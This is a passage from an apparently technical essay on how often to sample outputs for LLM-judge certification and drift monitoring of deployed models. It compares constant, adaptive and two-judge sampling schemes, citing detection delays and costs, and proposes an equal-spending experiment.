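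A low rate also suits operators who lose little by waiting. One company may already have a certified model in service and be in no hurry to replace it. Another may be free to release outputs without a certificate and want one only for its annual report. In both cases w is small. Each certificate still takes N calls, but the operator can spread them over months and keep its spending steady.

A constant random sample is a good way to estimate the failure rate month by month, because each month's figure comes from the same kind of sample and costs about the same, but it is a slow way to raise an alarm. In Cao's tests with a model that predicts income, a monitor that saw every label needed an average of 878 labels to detect the harmful shift to South Dakota's data and 794 to detect the one to West Virginia's. A monitor that sampled 1% of labels at random needed a similar number, about 829 and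 805, but collecting them took more than 80,000 rounds in each state.

With the same nominal 1% budget, a controller that used past labels to decide when to request more needed only about 4,260 and 3,730 rounds, but the budget did not limit its requests after the shift. *A quickest detection problem with an observation cost* (2015) penalizes both observation and delay, and conjectures that the best strategy is similar: observe nothing while a change seems unlikely, observe continuously once it seems plausible, and raise the alarm when it is nearly certain.

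A constant low rate is a poor choice for a new system that may release nothing until it is certified, for a model that needs frequent restarts, and for tests on outputs generated for testing. In all three cases, the operator waits longer for the certificate without saving any of the judge calls needed to obtain it.

### An experiment at equal spending

These comparisons combine calculations with results from separate experiments, each with its own data, baseline and measure of success. *CELEUS* works on a fixed pool, and Feng and colleagues look at their data only once. Cao compares schedules on one stream, but equalizes label budgets before the change rather than total spending. A direct test would run all four approaches on the same stream with the same total spending: a constant random sampling rate, a rate that depends on the output, a rate that changes over time, and a cheap judge on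 every output with trusted verdicts on a sample.

Total spending has to include calls to the cheap judge as well as the expensive one. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, cost about a sixteenth as much as the expensive judge, GPT-5. If each approach had a budget equal to the cost of running the expensive judge on 10% of outputs, running the cheap judge on every output would use nearly two thirds of it, and the rest would pay for expensive verdicts on 3.6% of outputs. That split may not be the best one. *Causal Judge Evaluation* used the expensive judge on 5% of its sample and calculated that 17% would have given the most precise estimates for the money. The split should therefore be chosen separately for each approach, on data that the final comparison doesn't use.

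The stream should include models whose failure rates are well below, just below and just above the budget, as well as a rise in the failure rate partway through. For each approach, the researchers would record the money spent and the rounds passed before the first certificate, the number of correct outputs released, the share of unsafe models certified and the delay in noticing the rise.

Reliably detecting a 10% difference between two approaches would take at least 400 runs of each. The number of verdicts needed for a certificate has a standard deviation of about 70% of its average, so with only 20 runs of each approach, the comparison would have a standard error of about 22%. The extra runs need not be expensive, because researchers can run both judges on every output once, store the verdicts and reveal each one only when an approach requests it. *CELEUS* simulates its labelling in the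 same way. At 3.16 seconds per call, the slower judge could process 10,000 outputs in under nine hours. Human labels would cost more, but the experiment needs them to show whether the certificates reflect real failures or only the judge's verdicts.
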